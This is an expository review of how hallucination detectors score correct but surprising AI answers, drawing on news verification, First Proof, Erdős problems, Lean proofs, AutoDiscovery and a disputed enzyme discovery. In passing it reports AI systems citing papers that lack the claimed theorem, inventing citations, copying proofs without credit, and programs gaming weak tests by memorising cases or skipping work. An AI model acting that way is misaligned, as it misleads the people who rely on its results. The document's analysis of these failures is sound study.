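For long answers, the last factor comes from the probability the model assigns to the claim without the retrieved text. Suppose this factor is 0.02 and P(true if faithful) is 0.9 for the claim that the United States captured Maduro. With a good article on the raid, P(faithful) might be 0.95, and the claim scores about 0.86. With an article from the previous month, P(faithful) might be 0.05, and the same true claim scores about 0.06. FRANQ doesn't automatically penalise claims missing from the retrieved text, but it relies on the model's memory to score them, which is little use for recent news.

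Web search doesn't seem to fully solve this problem. To label their data, Fadeeva and colleagues first had a version of GPT-4o with web search mark each claim as true, false or unverifiable. About 90% of its "true" labels were correct, but only about 40% of its "false" and "unverifiable" labels were. Some of these errors may be confusions between "false" and "unverifiable", but claims with either label clearly needed human review.

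### How a probe's reading moves in a conversation

A truth probe could in principle respond to a news article in the prompt, because a model's activations depend on all the text so far. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested this by placing sentences before a claim in older models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Related sentences generally changed the probes' outputs, but irrelevant sentences often did too.

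Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that the change can be a complete reversal. They trained a probe in Google's Gemma 3 27B on yes-or-no questions, including some where the prompt told the model to give the opposite of the real answer. They then replayed conversations in which a chatbot came to make strange claims, such as that it was a god. By the end, the probe rated false answers about the conversation's topic as more factual than true ones, while its ratings for basic science questions stayed accurate. An article could therefore raise a probe's rating of a true but unfamiliar claim, but a fabricated conversation could also raise its rating of a false one.

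*Not One Belief* reports that a probe's reading can also depend on whether a model sticks to its answer. The study trained a probe on the model's first answers to short questions and left it unchanged while a simulated user sent follow-up messages. With Qwen2.5-7B, the reading rose when the model corrected a wrong answer. It also rose when the model repeated its mistake, with an increase on 79 of 80 trivia questions. The reading fell when a correct answer became wrong, so it carried some information about truth, but an error became harder to detect once the model had repeated it. If the same thing happened with the Maduro question, asking again and getting a second denial would make the denial look more likely to be correct.

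The pattern held for Qwen2.5-7B on questions outside the probe's training set. Results from Llama-3-8B gave it some support after the study cut that model's answers short, but it did not hold for four other models.

The same study shows why searching for an answer helps more than asking the model again. Of 81 errors that remained after the question was repeated once, asking again up to the fifth turn corrected only two, while stating the right answer corrected 75 to 95%. On trivia questions, a retrieved sentence corrected 67 to 76% of persistent errors if it contained the answer, but at most 16% if it did not. Plausible wrong answers from the user also changed many correct answers, so this is the same tendency to follow supplied text that Wu and colleagues observed.

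### How often models doubt real events

*RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested models on about 6,000 claims, many of them from fact-checking sites. On widely accepted facts, GPT-4o's verdicts had a correlation of 0.190 with the truth, and it answered "Unknown" 4.1% of the time. On claims about reported events, the correlation was −0.001, which is no better than guessing, and it answered "Unknown" 32.2% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on events, with a correlation of 0.262, and answered "Unknown" 14.8% of the time. The claims from fact-checking sites date from 2020 to 2025, so the models' training data may have covered some of these events.

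These scores combine true claims that a model rejects with false ones that it accepts, so they aren't rates of false flags. The mix of true and false claims can also distort them. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy was 72.57% on claims from before its cutoff and 80.45% on later ones. The study interprets the rise as a sign of robust generalisation, but the mix of claims could also explain it. Fact-checkers tend to choose claims they suspect are false. If 80% of the later claims were false, a model would score 80% by denying everything, which is the behaviour that failed on 3 January.

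Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, compared how often four models called genuine articles fake in entertainment news and in hard news. DeepSeek-V3.2 did this 10.1 percentage points more often for entertainment news, and GPT-5.2 8.8 points more often. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable gap.

Rewriting the entertainment articles in the style of hard news had little consistent effect, so tone alone does not explain the gap. In a sample of the errors, Lai found that models sometimes treated claims about private life as impossible to verify or entertainment journalism as less credible. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to act as a fact-checker of entertainment news halved how often it flagged true articles as fake, with no detectable drop in how many fake articles it caught, but the same instruction barely helped GPT-5.2. The experiment shows that models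 can be prone to flagging a whole type of true report as fake, but it does not test recency, because the articles come from a dataset published in 2020, well before these models' training ended.

*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests recency and allows "ambiguous" as a verdict. Xu and colleagues collected 737 news events from November 2025 and had a model write 4,392 real, fake and ambiguous claims about them, which people then checked. Each of 22 models judged the claims using evidence available three days before the headline, on the same day or three days after. Xu and colleagues score the verdicts both against what turned out to be true and against what the evidence could support at the time.

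The two standards differ most before the event. Of the 1,468 claims labelled real, the early evidence could confirm only about 346, while evidence up to the day of the headline confirmed about 1,404. Models given the early evidence therefore scored poorly when judged by the eventual truth. The more capable ones regained much of the lost score when judged by what the evidence supported, because they answered "ambiguous". A chatbot that hadn't searched could have given the same answer about Maduro. That answer is hard to express with a single hallucination score, because a high score can mean either that evidence contradicts the claim or that the model has no evidence about it.

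## AI-written proofs and programs for open problems

People or software can check a proof or program as soon as it exists, even if nobody knew the answer beforehand, whereas a true report of a recent event needs outside confirmation. In mathematics and programming, researchers can therefore compare how much someone trusted a new answer with whether it was correct.

### Why agreement is a poor guide to proofs

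Voting suits short answers better than proofs, which may run to many pages. When a problem asks for a proof of a given statement, every attempt ends with that statement, so a detector that compares only the conclusions finds perfect agreement and zero entropy, however bad the arguments are. Comparing the arguments instead may put each correct proof in its own group, because two correct proofs can share almost no steps.

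First Proof, a series of tests organised by mathematicians, has produced examples of both problems. Its questions arose in the contributors' own research, and the contributors had answered them but not yet published the answers. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released the first ten questions in *First Proof* (February 2026). They explained that human experts had to grade the answers, partly because a question can have several correct proofs or counterexamples. In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran four AI systems once each on ten new problems. At least two expert referees judged each solution without knowing which system had written it, and a solution passed if it needed no more than minor revisions.

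Problem 9 was to find what certain coefficients in algebra count. Three systems gave correct answers, which differed from one another and from the contributors' own. The fourth system only sketched a strategy. If these four responses were samples from a single model, they would form four groups of one, with an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, the highest possible for four samples. Each correct answer would have a self-consistency of 25%.

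In Problem 5, the systems had to prove or disprove that a certain random process has at most one long-run equilibrium. All four worked towards the same answer, so a vote would have been unanimous. Only one system proved it, and the referees called its proof correct and novel. Another system claimed a complete proof but misquoted a theorem at the key step, and a non-specialist would have had trouble finding the error.

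Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. The referees found arguments that differed from the human ones on problems 3, 5 and 9. Problems 3 and 5 were also the only ones with exactly one passing solution. A rule that accepted a result only when several systems had proved it would have excluded two of the three problems with novel arguments.

Signals that average over a text have a different weakness, because they can score a proof highly even when one bad step invalidates it. If each of 100 steps has an independent 99% chance of being right, the whole proof has only a 37% chance of being right. A groundedness score, the share of supported claims, would be 99% for a 100-step proof with one fatal error. The referees noticed that AI solutions tended to explain routine parts in great detail and gloss over the hardest steps, so most of a failed proof can be sound.

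### How often an attempt succeeds

The table gives the number of correct solutions out of ten in the second and third batches. Most of the systems are harnesses, meaning programs that call a language model many times to draft, check and revise a solution. The third-batch results come from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

| Batch | System | Correct out of ten |
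|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | ProofCouncil | 6 |
| June 2026 | UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 |
| June 2026 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 |
| June 2026 | Momus | 1 |
| October 2026 | ProofCouncil | 9 |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| October 2026 | MerLean | 4 |
| October 2026 | Siege | 3 |
| October 2026 | Humanize | 0 |

Technical faults made ProofCouncil lose one submission in June and corrupted part of Momus's run. Siege did not submit five of its ten solutions in October. Scores in that batch ran from −1 to 1, with zero for a missing solution, so withholding a solution could score higher than submitting it. Three of the five solutions Siege submitted counted as correct, a lower share than GPT-6 Astra's seven out of ten.

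These problems already had short human proofs. Success is rarer on open problems, and announcements of breakthroughs leave out the failures. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes one release for which the number of attempts is known. OpenAI attempted about 4,000 problems with an internal model and published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results, about half of them unverified at the time. That is roughly one family for every eleven problems. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) addresses selective reporting by testing models on randomly sampled conjectures.

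A model that solves a problem in only 5% of its runs can still make a discovery, because 45 independent runs give it a 90% chance of at least one correct proof (1 − 0.95^45 ≈ 0.90). But someone has to find that proof among more than 40 failures. By the rule from Bayes' theorem that Aksu uses for checking minority answers, a check that accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones raises the chance that an accepted proof is right from 5% to only 32%. To raise it to 95%, the check would have to accept at most about one in 400 wrong proofs while still accepting 90% of correct ones.

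Repeated runs are also expensive. ProofCouncil's single attempt at the June problems cost $3,186, so the ten samples that semantic entropy normally uses would cost about $32,000.

### What developers trusted before the experts checked

The first batch of First Proof is a small test of confidence, because two companies recorded which solutions they trusted before experts had finished checking them.

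OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems just after the deadline. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said six had a high chance of being correct. The magazine described most of the outside submissions as convincing nonsense. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), published six days later, reports that the company had lost confidence in its solution to Problem 2 but still thought the other five were likely correct. OpenAI's staff contributed to the judgement, as they had sometimes suggested strategies, passed on comments from experts and chosen the best of several attempts.

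Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, a mathematics agent that generates, checks and revises its own proofs, in FirstProof. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, ran two versions of it without human help. Both returned solutions to the same six problems and none to the other four. For each of the six, most of the experts consulted judged the better solution correct, though the vote on Problem 8 was five to two.

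The team had emailed its own verdicts to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline. These verdicts covered nine solutions, leaving out a third version that the team stopped early.

| Verdict before the deadline | Later judged correct | Later judged flawed or inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 2 | 1 |

So people, not software, wrongly flagged two of the seven correct solutions. One case was a misunderstanding between an expert and the lead author. The other was Problem 7, which had appeared in a book as an open problem and on which Aletheia used about ten times as much computing as on anything before. The second version's solution arrived late, and the team lacked the expertise to check it in time. They guessed that it was wrong, based on their experience with solutions of similar complexity. All three experts who assessed it later agreed that it was correct.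 Relying on past experience is sensible when most long proofs fail, but it makes people more likely to reject a long proof that is correct.

Aletheia's abstentions were a cruder signal. Aletheia returned nothing for problems 4 and 6, but OpenAI produced likely correct solutions to both, so at least some of the abstentions reflect the limits of that agent rather than of AI at the time.

In the second batch, the systems acknowledged some of their failures but not all. The referees' summaries mention five submissions that the systems acknowledged were only partial solutions, and all five failed. Most of the other 17 failures were harder to spot. In Problem 4, for example, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the result from a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. It attributed this theorem to an earlier paper that doesn't contain it.

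### Aletheia on the Erdős problems

Aletheia had an earlier and larger test in December 2025. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, gave it all 700 problems then marked as open in Thomas Bloom's online database of conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Solutions that Aletheia returned as possibly correct | 212 |
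| Solutions that people could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct for the problem Erdős intended | 13 |
| Apparently new | 5 |

Aletheia's verifier, the part that checks its proofs, greatly reduced the work for human experts, but 68.5% of the gradable solutions it accepted were fundamentally flawed. In First Proof two months later, nine of the 12 solutions from two versions of Aletheia were correct by majority judgement. Feng and colleagues attribute the better result to improvements in the agent and its models, but the problems were also different.

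We can't tell from the published counts how many correct solutions Aletheia discarded. It let through technically correct solutions to 63 of the 700 problems. If it had found such solutions to 70 problems, it discarded 10% of them, but if it had found 150, it discarded 87, or 58%. To measure the rate of false flags, experts would have to grade a sample of the rejected solutions, which is tedious because most are probably wrong.

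Another 50 solutions were technically correct but answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask. Some problems contained copying errors or omissions, and in others Aletheia had chosen the wrong meaning of an ambiguous term. Of the 13 meaningful solutions, five pointed to answers already in the literature and three were rediscoveries. The remaining five were new as far as the team could tell, although three solved only part of a problem. None would have justified a research paper by itself. The experts spent longer finding out whether a solution was already known than checking whether it was correct.

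### Language models as proof checkers

None of these evaluations scored proofs with semantic entropy, self-consistency or a truth probe. The best existing candidate for detecting hallucinations in new proofs is a verifier, a language model trained or prompted to look for errors in a proof. It checks the argument itself, so it can in principle accept a proof that appeared in only one of a hundred runs.

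Success on contest problems does not guarantee success on research. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia, with its verifier, scored 95.1% on a set of olympiad-level proofs, but only 31.5% of its gradable Erdős solutions were technically correct. For First Proof, the team also prompted a model to review Aletheia's solutions as a journal referee. The model rejected one attempt, at Problem 3, and marked ten of the remaining 12 solutions as correct and two as fixable. Experts later faulted two of the ten, one because it was based on a misreading of the question and the other because it left too much unproved. The model rewrote the two fixable solutions, but one still contained a fatal error.

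*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), which tests a verifier based on GPT-5.4, uses that error as a case study. The flawed solution applied a rule for multiplying a topological quantity without checking whether the rule's conditions were met. The verifier had trouble refuting this step because counterexamples were scarce on the web and absent from the model's own knowledge. Without guidance, the verifier was also likely to flag a legitimate assumption as a mistake. Specialists conventionally assume that the groups in this problem have a property called linearity, which does not hold in general. The researchers added this assumption to the problem to prevent the false flag.

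A verifier's accuracy can therefore also depend on how familiar the area is. It has fewer counterexamples and unwritten conventions to draw on in a new area than in a well-covered one, so it is more likely to miss real errors and to flag sound steps as wrong.

Checking citations is easier, and it resembles ordinary hallucination detection. In the second batch, referees found a wrong or invented citation in at least 13 of the 39 submissions. A perfect citation checker would have caught ten of the 22 failures and wrongly flagged three of the 17 passing solutions. Missing citations would have been a worse signal, since many correct solutions also left out work they should have credited.

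The referees' reports now serve as test data for verifiers. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) rewrites each proof in a more structured form before checking it, and first tests whether the proof addresses the assigned problem. That test would help with one submission to Problem 4, which proved a weaker theorem than the one requested. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) releases grades from humans and three language models for another set of proofs. With such data, researchers can measure how often a verifier rejects correct proofs and compare the rates for familiar and novel arguments.

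### Proofs that a program can check

The strongest results of 2026 relied on proofs in Lean, a programming language in which every step of a proof is written as code, rather than on a language model's judgement. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or from results already proved. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts this literal procedure with the statistical workings of a language model. The kernel's check does not depend on how probable the text is or how many attempts failed, so it treats an unusual proof the same way as a routine one.

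The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, describes the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with the company's model Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge does not yet understand all of the arguments. The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of formal mathematics, certified the proof the day after its release.

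They and other mathematicians ruled out several ways in which a successful check could mislead:

- **A faulty checker.** They ran the proof through several independently written checkers. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of these come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.
- **Interfering code.** Lean files can run code of their own, so the communities checked an inert export of the proof instead of relying on the original files.
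- **A hidden assumption.** Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, as HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) describes.
- **The wrong statement.** Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matches Mathlib's existing definition of the Riemann hypothesis, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

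The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is the claim that any smooth space with the basic shape of the four-dimensional sphere is smoothly equivalent to it. On 4 December 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved it by constructing spaces that match the sphere continuously but not smoothly. The work fills six papers, about 465 pages in total. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证*, the main paper uses a tool from knot theory to distinguish these spaces from the sphere, while the Lean proof reaches the same conclusion by a different route. The Lean proof covers the central claim that the conjecture is false, but not all the other claims in the papers, such as those about how to assemble the new spaces from simpler pieces.

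### What a formal check leaves open

A Lean proof guarantees only the statement in the code, so a person still has to confirm that this statement expresses the open problem. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) makes this point about ten results that OpenAI released with Lean certificates in August 2026. The check was straightforward for the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already contained a definition, but it would often have been the hardest part for the Erdős problems. Lean would have accepted a correct proof of a misprinted problem.

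The proof in the paper may also differ from the proof in the code. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, and supplied a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the code did not match the argument in the paper. Hansen believes the code does solve the problem. The formal check therefore supports the result, but it does not show that the paper's argument is sound.

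Lean also does not check whether a result is new. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) calls for a separate test of novelty, citing First Proof solutions that had translated a published proof without crediting it. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The answers were correct, but according to SiliconANGLE (2026) the model had only found existing solutions that Bloom did not know about.

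The lack of a formal proof is poor evidence of an error. Only a tiny part of the research literature exists in Lean, so an author may have to formalise many older results before formalising a new proof. All 17 passing solutions in First Proof's second batch were ordinary written proofs. A rule that accepted only Lean proofs would have rejected them all, including the novel solution to Problem 5.

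### Programs and automatic scoring

For programs, tests can replace a proof checker. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, asks a language model for many candidate programs, runs and scores them, and uses the best tenth to generate more, a cycle it can repeat tens of thousands of times. Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025) describes a trial on 67 mathematical problems, most of which involved finding the largest or smallest value of something. The system matched the best known solution to most and improved on a few. Kyu-Hwan Lee, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, told the newspaper that such a system can be useful even if it is wrong eight times out of ten, because its solutions are easy to check.

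One could apply semantic entropy to programs by running them on the same inputs and grouping those that give the same outputs. This would group equivalent programs even if they were written differently, but it would work badly for discovery. Suppose ten programs search for the largest set of points that obeys some rule. Nine find a set of 50 points, which matches the known record, and one finds a set of 51. The new record gets a self-consistency of 10%, and a majority vote discards it. A scoring program can count the 51 points and check that they obey the rule.

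A program can get a high score without solving the problem if the test is flawed. If the tests for a sorting program always use the same three lists, a program that stores three sorted lists gets full marks without being able to sort. A speed test that doesn't check the output has a similar loophole, because a program can run faster by skipping the work. A search through thousands of candidates is likely to find such loopholes, since it keeps whatever scores best. Hidden test cases and randomly generated inputs help, and so does having an expert read the winning program. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives an example of expert review. A system called TTT-Discover wrote code for a graphics processor that ran over 15% faster than the best human version. The experts who had set the task inspected the code and judged it genuine, describing it as a better execution of a familiar strategy.

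Software can also come with a formal proof that it meets its specification. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), a team of AI agents proved all 4,257 statements in a set of program-verification modules over about 16 days. When the proof checker rejected an attempt, an agent used the error message to revise it. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) compares 341 machine-written proofs about seL4, a small operating-system kernel, with human-written ones. The checker accepted all 341, although 93.55% differed from the human proofs. A detector that required a match with the human proof would have wrongly flagged 319.

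Much research has no such checker. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that the benchmarks agents do well on cover only narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify. Its two case studies offer early evidence that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

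## Surprise to the model and surprise to people

A detector's score for an unexpected answer matters more when no formal check is available. The answer may be unexpected to the model that generated it, to the people who read it, or to both.

### Four kinds of correct answer

In this section, an answer is familiar to a model if the model gives it in most samples and rates it as probable. There are four cases, depending on whether the answer is familiar to the model and whether people already know it. Every answer in the table is correct.

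| | Known to people | Unknown to people |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar to the model | Paris is the capital of France | The sum of two long numbers that nobody has added before |
| Unfamiliar to the model | The capture of Maduro, for a model trained before 2026 | What a newly found enzyme does, if one guess in ten is right |

Semantic entropy, self-consistency and P(True) are calculated from the model alone, so they can reflect how surprising an answer is to the model but not how surprising it is to people. Surprise to the model predicts a truth probe's score less well, because a probe can sometimes pick out a correct answer that the model seldom gives. The probe's score still doesn't depend on what people know. A groundedness score checks a hypothesis against published papers, so it depends mainly on how surprising the hypothesis is to people.

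Correct answers that are new to people also tend to be unfamiliar to models, because models learn from text about what people know. Suppose that 90% of the correct answers people already know are familiar to a model, and 30% of those they don't know. A detector that flags every unfamiliar answer would then wrongly flag 10% of the first group and 70% of the second. A test that used only known answers would measure only the 10% error rate.

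### Searching for surprise

Detectors treat a model's low confidence in an answer as a sign that the answer may be wrong. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) instead uses low confidence to find interesting results. Its system receives a dataset but no research question. It proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs code to test it on the data, and looks for results that contradict the model's expectations.

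1. **Before the experiment.** GPT-4o judges 30 times whether the hypothesis is true or false. If k of the judgements are "true", the system represents the model's belief as a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 31 − k. A Beta distribution spreads belief over the possible values of a probability. With parameters a and b, its mean is a/(a + b), and it generally becomes narrower as a + b grows.
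2. **After the experiment.** GPT-4o makes 30 more judgements with the results in its prompt. If m of these are "true", the new parameters are 1 + k + m and 61 − k − m.
3. **Score.** The system computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. The result counts as a surprise only if the mean has moved to the other side of 0.5 or exactly to it.

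For example, suppose 24 of the 30 judgements before the experiment are "true". The distribution is Beta(25, 7), with a mean of 0.78. If only three of the 30 judgements afterwards are "true", the distribution becomes Beta(28, 34), with a mean of 0.45, and the divergence is about 7.6 nats. If seven were "true", the mean would fall only to 0.52 and the result would score zero. The rule is strictest for the firmest beliefs. When all 30 judgements before the experiment are "true", all 30 afterwards have to be "false" for the result to count.

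A tree search selects which earlier results to build on, favouring branches that have produced surprises while still trying less explored ones. With 500 hypotheses for each of 21 datasets, it found 5 to 29% more surprises than competing search methods.

The system combines the two sets of judgements itself because GPT-4o doesn't do so reliably. In one check, GPT-4o's belief that health strongly predicts lifespan averaged 0.96. When the prompt listed 25 facts for the claim and 25 against it, the average fell to 0.51, roughly what the facts alone would suggest. The system's explicit calculation gave 0.74.

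In February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no judgements with five options from "definitely false" to "definitely true", because forced choices can exaggerate a moderate belief. The sampling temperature of 0.7 also exaggerates belief, turning a 75% probability of "true" into about 83%. They also now score the change in the mean instead of the divergence.

Three raters, each with a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical field, judged whether each hypothesis was surprising. Of the results that surprised the model, 67% also surprised the raters (95% interval: 63 to 71%). The figure was only 11% when the search was instead guided by asking the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising.

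The 67% may be slightly too high, because the rates for raters with low, medium and high familiarity with the subject were 64%, 66% and 62%, and an overall average can't exceed all three. The paper calls the raters domain experts, but they needed only a degree in a broad field to be recruited. Someone outside a specialism can be surprised by a result that specialists have known for years. The paper describes surprise to the model as "only a proxy for novelty to humans".

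Most of the surprises were hypotheses that the model had rated likely but the data did not support. Hypotheses that the model had rated unlikely but the data supported were less common, and these are closer to the correct answers that a detector would flag.

By Bayes' theorem, a surprising result is also more likely to be a fluke. If an experiment supports 90% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones, a hypothesis that started with a 5% chance of being true has only a 49% chance after the experiment supports it. A search through 500 hypotheses that rewards surprise will tend to collect such flukes. In a sample of 175 experiments, 98% of the programs carried out the planned test, but a correct program can still find a chance pattern.

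### Move 37

The Go program AlphaGo could assign a low probability to a move and still choose it. DeepMind trained one of the program's neural networks to predict the moves of strong human players. A separate network, trained on games the program had played against itself, estimated who would win from a given position.

In March 2016, AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. In the second game, which AlphaGo won, its move 37 was so unusual that a commentator thought it was a mistake. According to David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, the program put the chance of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000. But when AlphaGo evaluated the positions that could follow, it rated the move best.

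A detector based on the human-move predictor would have flagged move 37, because ten samples from that predictor would have included it only about 0.1% of the time. AlphaGo could overrule the prediction because the rules of Go determine who wins, so its games against itself provided labels that didn't depend on human opinion.

Two games later, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had also given about one chance in 10,000. This time the program responded badly and lost. It searches moves less thoroughly when its predictor gives them a low probability, which may be why it was unprepared. A separate evaluation can show that an improbable answer is good, but only if the system examines that answer closely enough.

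### Known to whom?

A result can be new to some people and not to others. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026), Anthropic announced that Claude had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system contains a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. In viruses that infect bacteria, the enzyme's gene is next to a partner gene and a row of repeated DNA sequences. The repeats resemble those in CRISPR, the bacterial immune system from which scientists developed a gene-editing tool.

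Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, describes how Claude agents searched a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for 21.5 hours and filed 19 reports for people to review. One agent, reading raw DNA, noted that it could see a repeat pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats and searched the scientific literature before filing its report.

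Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he first came across the enzymes in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them. The team had identified the repeats more than a year before the announcement but had not published this work. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the reporters, "Many of us know about these systems."

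Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Both accounts can be true, because specialists could already have known about a system that was new to the published literature. Whether the finding was new also depends on which part of it one means. According to *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026), the enzyme itself was already known, and Claude's contribution was to recognise the significance of the repeats and the partner gene beside it. The system's function is still unknown. The agent's literature search could find only published work, so it could not have revealed what the Copenhagen team knew.

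The dispute also concerns whether the model was already familiar with the systems. Mestre had given Claude drafts describing them and worried that Anthropic had trained later models on those drafts. Anthropic denies training Claude on users' conversations. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes Mestre as saying that he doesn't allege deliberate copying, but finds it more plausible that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than Anthropic's account suggests.

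A detector could not settle this dispute. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues attribute the agent's observation to internal signals that respond to repeated DNA. Those signals fit their account that the model noticed the pattern for itself, but they don't show where its knowledge came from, because a model that had read about the system could also respond to the repeats.

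Reviewers can also mistake a copied idea for a new one. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for earlier work resembling 50 research documents written by language models, rather than to rate the ideas for novelty and feasibility as earlier studies had. The experts judged that 24% paraphrased existing work or borrowed significantly from it without credit. With only 50 documents, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 14 to 37%. Automated plagiarism detectors did not reliably catch this copying. Hallucination detectors are not designed to, and they could give a low risk score to a sound idea copied from a paper the model has learned well.

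### When the model alone cannot settle a fact

Suppose a model proposes that the new enzyme system edits genes, and a detector gives this statement a risk score of 0.8. The detector calculates that score from the model's weights, the prompt and some random draws, none of which depends on whether later experiments confirm the statement. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the statement whether it is true or false, so the flag is wrong if the statement turns out to be true.

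This argument holds only if everything the detector uses would have been the same whether the fact in question was true or false. In that case, no score calculated from it can track the fact. A fact that people haven't settled yet may not meet this condition. For example, an enzyme's function may have left traces in DNA sequences that scientists published long ago. If the model's training data includes those sequences or descriptions of them, what the detector uses might have been different had the enzyme worked differently, so the score could carry some information about the enzyme's function. The argument applies more fully to a private person's birthday that appears nowhere in the training data.

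A score can be a useful forecast even when it can't separate correct claims from incorrect ones. Suppose a model proposes 100 enzyme functions, ten of them are right, and nothing in M distinguishes those ten from the rest. A well-calibrated model gives each proposal a 10% chance of being true, which correctly implies that most are wrong. But the AUROC is 0.5, and a detector that flags everything below 50% flags all 100 proposals, including the ten correct ones. Better calibration would not help, because the model is already perfectly calibrated.

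The argument does not apply when the answer can be worked out from what the model knows. Two given numbers have only one sum, so the right answer cannot change while the model and the numbers stay the same. The same is true of a theorem that follows from axioms the model has learned, and of the best move in a Go position. In these cases a score could in principle track whether an answer is correct, even if nobody knows the correct answer yet. Whether it does so in practice depends on how much of the reasoning the model has done and how well. A probe applied before the model has worked out a proof may have nothing to detect.

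Many scientific hypotheses fall between these cases. If one paper reports that a drug blocks a protein and another reports that a tumour needs that protein, a model can infer that the drug might slow the tumour. This inference makes the hypothesis plausible, but whether the drug works in patients also depends on facts that neither paper contains.

M also depends on the fact when the prompt contains new evidence about it. AutoDiscovery's second set of judgements can follow the truth because the model is given the result of an experiment. Its first set is based on the same kind of information as P(True) and has the same limit.

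### The blindness test

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tests a related prediction called "detector blindness": that detectors based only on a model's own probabilities miss an important source of error. The study compares a model with a stronger one, which it calls an oracle. For each possible next token, it calculates

δ = log p_M − log p_O,

where p_M is the probability from the model and p_O the one from the oracle. It averages over the tokens the model might choose and calls the variance of δ "risk".

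Suppose a model gives two possible tokens a probability of 0.5 each, while the oracle gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The risk is about 1.21, but it would be zero if the oracle also gave them 0.5 each. The model's entropy is 0.69 nats in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

This follows from the definition, because risk depends on a second model. But the model's own probabilities can still give some indication of the risk. The study finds that entropy and risk rise together when a model makes its first unsupported claim. Entropy then halves within one token, while risk takes three to five tokens to halve.

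To test the prediction, Chakrabarti measured the semantic entropy of unsupported claims in long answers from four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Chakrabarti compared the first claim in each run of unsupported claims with those that immediately followed it. Average semantic entropy was 28 to 34% lower for the later claims, falling from 0.365 to 0.264 nats in the smallest model and from 0.255 to 0.167 in the largest. These runs contained 10,900 later claims and 2,858 first ones, so the method gave a weaker warning for most of the errors.

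One likely reason is that a false claim makes related false claims more predictable. For example, a model that has just given the wrong home town for a politician may then confidently name a school in that town.

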